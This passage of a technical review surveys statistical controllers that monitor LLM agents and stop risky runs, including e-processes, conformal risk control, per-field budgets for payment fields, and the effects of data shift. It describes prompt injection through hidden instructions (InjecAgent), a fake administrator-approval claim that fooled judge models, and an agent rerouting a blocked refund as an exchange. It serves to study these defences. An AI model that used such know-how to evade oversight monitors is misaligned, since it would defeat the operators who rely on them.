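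The alarm level of 20 is reliable only if g is exact. E-valuator therefore records the highest value of M in each past successful run and sets the alarm level from those values. With the settings that Sadhuka and colleagues used, a 5% limit needs at least 116 successful runs, because with fewer the alarm never sounds.

They tested the method on six sets of maths and factual questions. These are the results on HotpotQA with a loose limit of 40% on good runs stopped:

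| Method | Good runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original score, fixed threshold | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated e-process, alarm based on 1/α | 41% | 84% |
| Original score, threshold set from past runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator stopped the most failing runs among the methods that kept false alarms within the limit. Recalibrating the original score did not control false alarms, because calibration at each step doesn't limit the share of runs in which the score crosses a threshold at some point.

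The 40% limit caps the share of good runs stopped, so it doesn't control how many failing runs finish. E-valuator let 22% of failing runs finish here, and a controller that never stopped a run would also meet the limit. The reduction in tokens per correct answer can also be small. On a set of competition maths problems, the method used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers, so tokens per correct answer fell by about 2%.

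To limit the failures it lets through, a shop can reverse the test, as Sadhuka and colleagues mention. The controller then collects evidence that the run will succeed and allows the refund only when that evidence reaches 20. At most 5% of failing runs would be allowed to issue the refund. If 20% of all runs fail, that is at most 1% of runs started. But good runs without strong evidence of success would also have to wait for an employee.

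### A limit that holds throughout deployment

An e-process can also track a series of outputs. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of an assistant's released answers to fail a rule-based medical check. An early cluster of failures would break the contract even if the long-run average were below 5%.

Their method keeps a separate e-process for each of 15 possible thresholds, this time collecting evidence that the threshold is safe. After each output that a threshold would have released, its value changes by a factor of

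1 + b × α if the output passes, or 1 − b × (1 − α) if it fails

Here b is the size of the bet, which the method adjusts as results come in. With b = 0.5 and α = 0.05, a pass multiplies the value by 1.025 and a failure by 0.525, so one failure cancels about 26 passes. The system releases outputs at the loosest threshold with a high enough value, and releases nothing until some threshold qualifies. For an overall error probability of 5%, the required value is about 490, which would take about 250 passes in a row at this bet.

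With high probability, the failure rate among released outputs then always stays below α plus a margin that shrinks as more outputs are released. This proof also needs assumptions about the score, in particular that looser thresholds carry more risk and that a safe threshold does not suddenly become unsafe.

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on eight sets of specialist questions, with ten repetitions at each of six limits. It never exceeded the limit in these 480 tests. Ordinary conformal risk control also stayed within the limit in every test, but it released no outputs in 26 of the 48 combinations of question set and limit. A method that reweights past data exceeded the limit in 142 tests. At the limits Khosravi and Huo highlight, which range from 5% to 25%, their method released 29% to 72% of outputs.

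In the tests on changing data, the method kept to the risk limit in all 16 deliberately unfavourable orderings of the questions, but released no outputs in nine of them. This contradicts the paper's claim that, of the methods tested, only this one both kept to the limit and released outputs in every setting.

The system also has to check the outputs it withholds, or it could never gather the evidence to start releasing any. If the result of the check were always available before release, the hospital could block every answer that failed, so the method is most useful when the result arrives later. The tests covered single answers with an automatic check, while a shop might learn about a wrong refund only when the customer complains.

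### Whole runs, phone actions and individual fields

ToolChain-CRC applies conformal risk control to agents that search for documents and use tools. A run counts as a failure if any of its steps failed, even if the final answer looks fine. To score a run, Opoku and Banahene combine the risk scores of its steps:

run score = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T)

The same product performed badly as a probability estimate. Here it only has to rank the runs, but it can still rank them poorly. A careful 50-step run with a risk score of 0.02 at every step gets 0.64, so it ranks as riskier than a run with one alarming step at 0.60 and no other risk, which gets 0.60.

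The full method also gives more weight to past runs that resemble current ones, in case the agent's tools or tasks have changed. In four of the tests, Opoku and Banahene made document search less reliable partway through and set a limit of 8%. The table gives the accepted failure rate after the change and, in brackets, the overall share of runs that triggered an intervention.

| Test | Final answer only | Whole run, fixed threshold | Whole run, weighted |
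|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool use | 10.4% (57%) | 1.3% (64%) | 0.6% (68%) |
| Harder simulated tasks | 10.4% (75%) | 0.4% (81%) | 0.3% (85%) |
| Document search | 31.7% (45%) | About 0% (68%) | About 0% (69%) |
| Question-answering agent | 12.2% (59%) | 1.0% (55%) | 1.0% (58%) |

Nearly all the improvement came from scoring the whole run. Weighting added little and led to more interventions. The whole-run methods were also far stricter than the 8% limit required, so they probably rejected many good runs.

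Weighting also reduces how much evidence the past runs provide. Suppose 10 of 100 past runs used a certain tool and half of new runs will. Each of those 10 runs gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each of the other 90 gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 36, so the 100 weighted runs provide about as much evidence as 36 unweighted runs would.

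The proof for the weighted method requires a safety margin that depends on the effective sample size. With 50 possible thresholds and 95% confidence, this margin alone exceeds the 8% limit unless the effective sample size is at least 540. The proof also adds a term for any remaining difference between past and current runs. When Opoku and Banahene estimated the full margin on one of their simulations, its median was 67.5 percentage points, although the actual failure rate was 0.3%. A developer can treat a margin that large as a warning that the old data no longer apply, but it is too large for a useful guarantee.

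Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, set a risk budget for the individual actions of agents that operate a phone. One model scores the risk of each tap, swipe or text entry before it happens. If the score is above a threshold set by conformal risk control, a second model decides whether to ask the user, tell the agent to reconsider, or abort. Feng and colleagues tested the system on Phone-Harm, a set they wrote of 150 harmful and 150 normal tasks with a harm label for each step. They report that CORA met its risk limit and balanced safety, helpfulness and interruptions better than the alternatives.

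Feng and colleagues describe a 1% budget as limiting harmful actions to 1% of autonomous actions. Their formula gives a weaker guarantee, because blocked actions count as harmless but still count toward the total number of actions. If the controller blocks half of all proposed actions, up to 2% of the actions it allows could be harmful. The risk also adds up over a run. At 1% per proposed action, runs with 50 proposals could produce an average of one harmful action every two runs.

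An overall limit can also hide failures in a small but important part of each action. A payment call, for example, contains an account number, an amount and perhaps a message. Text from a web page may reasonably influence the message but should never change the account. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found that target fields, such as recipients and accounts, made up about 12% of all fields in its data. If every violation occurred in those fields, a 1% limit over all fields would allow violations in about 8% of target fields (1%/0.12).

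The danger appeared in their tests on InjecAgent, a benchmark with hidden instructions meant to take over an agent. The controller met an overall limit of 10%, with a violation rate of 2.9% over all fields, but it let through every target field that an attack had changed.

Rahman and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold and budget for each type of field. With a 1% budget for target fields, the violation rate was 0–0.3% across six language models. Controllers with a single threshold had violation rates of up to 21.2%. Utility scores were lower with separate thresholds, at 9.4–14.9%, while the least strict single-threshold method reached 43.0%. The risk score in this comparison was computed with access to the attacker's text, which a real controller would not have.

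Separate budgets need enough data for each type of field. The calibration sets had 145 to 531 target fields per model, enough for a 1% limit. They had at most 22 credential fields, such as passwords, so the lowest possible limit for credentials averaged 6.7% to 63.6%, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues combine rare types into one high-risk group, but the group can still meet its limit while one type in it fails more often than that limit.

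### When no useful threshold exists

Some limits are out of reach whatever the method. Suppose 400 of 1,000 runs would fail and the shop wants at most 5% failures among accepted runs. Even if the controller rejected only failing runs, it would have to reject 369 of them. In general, Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that the share of rejected cases must be at least

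(μ − α) / (1 − α)

where μ is the failure rate with no controller and α is the limit. Better calibration data can't lower this minimum. An agent with a 22% success rate, like Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Pro, would have to withhold at least 77% of its work to meet a 5% limit. Its confidence in finished code had an AUROC of only 0.51, so in practice it would have to withhold nearly everything.

Kotte tested conformal methods on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and failure-rate limit, with limits from 5% to 20%. Each task required a single output, such as names extracted from text or an answer to a question. The methods certified a threshold in only 51 to 80 combinations, depending on the statistical bound. In many of the others, the model's failure rate was far above the limit.

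Too little data can have the same effect. Ray tested 23 models as judges of whether an agent's instructions were legitimate or came from an attacker. With a limit of 5% on missed attacks, the method blocked everything for every judge. The data contained only 35 attacks, and Ray used about half of them to set the threshold. With 18 attacks, the smallest limit the rule can support is 1/19, or 5.3%, so the method would have blocked everything even with a perfect judge. At a 10% limit, one of the better judges missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of legitimate instructions.

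### New tools and tasks

A threshold can stop working when the agent gets a new tool or faces a different kind of task. In one setting, Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another where the failure rate was above the limit. The moved thresholds broke the limit in 14 of 16 cases, and adjusting them after each result did not prevent this. An e-process monitor with access to every outcome did not certify a threshold in any of the 16 cases.

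A change can also make a controller useless without making it unsafe. When Li applied traffic classifiers to a different dataset, their prediction sets missed the correct label every time, even though the classifiers' first choice was right in up to 78% of cases. Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty because no label's confidence reached the old threshold. A controller that abstains on empty sets would do no harm here, but almost no work either. The sudden rise in abstentions would at least alert the developer before any outcomes were known.

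Reweighting past data can help if the change affects only the mix of cases. CORA's weights compare how often each app appears in past and current use. If a banking app's share rises from 2% to 10%, its past actions count five times as much. Reweighting doesn't help with an app that never appeared before, or with one whose new layout makes the same actions riskier. The safest fix is to collect new labelled runs and send more cases to employees until there are enough runs. The audit of predictors on unfamiliar agents showed that a good result with one agent is weak evidence that a predictor will work with another.

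### Adversarial inputs

An attacker can make a dangerous action look safe. Ray added a 16-token claim of administrator approval to the text given to 11 judges, while leaving the instruction itself unchanged. With a fixed threshold, the share of attacks missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the judges.

Ray proves that if an attack can raise the chance of a miss by at most η at each of H steps, the limit on unsafe runs rises from α to at most α + Hη. Small effects can therefore add up over a long run, so that with 50 steps and η = 0.1 percentage points, a 5% limit becomes 10%.

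The developer can compensate by subtracting η from the budget for each step. But the 50-step budget allows only 0.1% per step, so this is impossible against attacks as strong as those in Ray's test. The subtraction also requires a proven upper limit on η, and testing a few attacks gives only a lower limit. A more practical defence is to limit what untrusted text can influence. CORA fixes the user's goal at the start and treats text on the screen as evidence, never as instructions. This should make attacks harder, but the model that scores the risk still has to read the screen, so malicious text could still affect its scores.

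### How the controller changes the data

Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. If the controller blocks a return, the refund agent might try to file the same request as an exchange. Runs recorded without a controller contain no such attempts, so they can't show how often the second attempt would do harm.

Ray proves this with two imaginary systems that behave identically as long as nothing intervenes, and whose judges are equally accurate. When a controller blocks an action, one system ends the run safely and the other proposes a new harmful action. However much data developers collect from runs without a controller, they cannot tell which system they have.

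Ray ran a small agent on 389 tasks with and without a controller. With a strict controller, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. With a more lenient controller, the numbers were 29 and 22. Some of these differences may be chance variation between runs, and the lenient controller's net benefit was too small to be reliable. In a larger test of 949 runs, the strict controller reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%. It did so by blocking 78% of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%.

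One fix is to stop the agent at the first block and hand the case to an employee. Up to that point the run is the same as it would have been without a controller, so the old records remain valid. But the agent can't correct itself, even when a simple retry would have worked. To allow retries, the shop has to collect new runs with the controller on, and it may need to do so again each time it changes the threshold.

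The usual loss also counts every stopped run as harmless. If employees sometimes fail after a handover, or if the agent leaves an exchange half-finished, the shop has to count those failures against the budget separately.

The controller also affects which outcomes the shop can learn from later. Suppose employees take over all the risky runs and complete them. If the shop records these runs as successes and retrains the estimator on them, the estimator will learn that risky-looking prefixes usually end well. The new controller will then let similar runs continue without an employee, and many will fail. Removing the handovers from the data avoids this mistake but leaves the shop with no data on runs above the threshold.

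To keep learning about those runs, the shop can let a small random share of them continue. If it did this for 5% of the 400 riskier runs in the earlier example, 20 would continue and about nine would fail, at a cost of roughly $450. Each of the 20 would have to count 20 times in the next calibration, which would make the result imprecise. A cheaper option is to have employees note whether the agent's proposed refund was correct before they change it. The shop would then get a label for nearly every blocked refund without paying out any wrong ones, though it still wouldn't know what the agent would have done later in the run.
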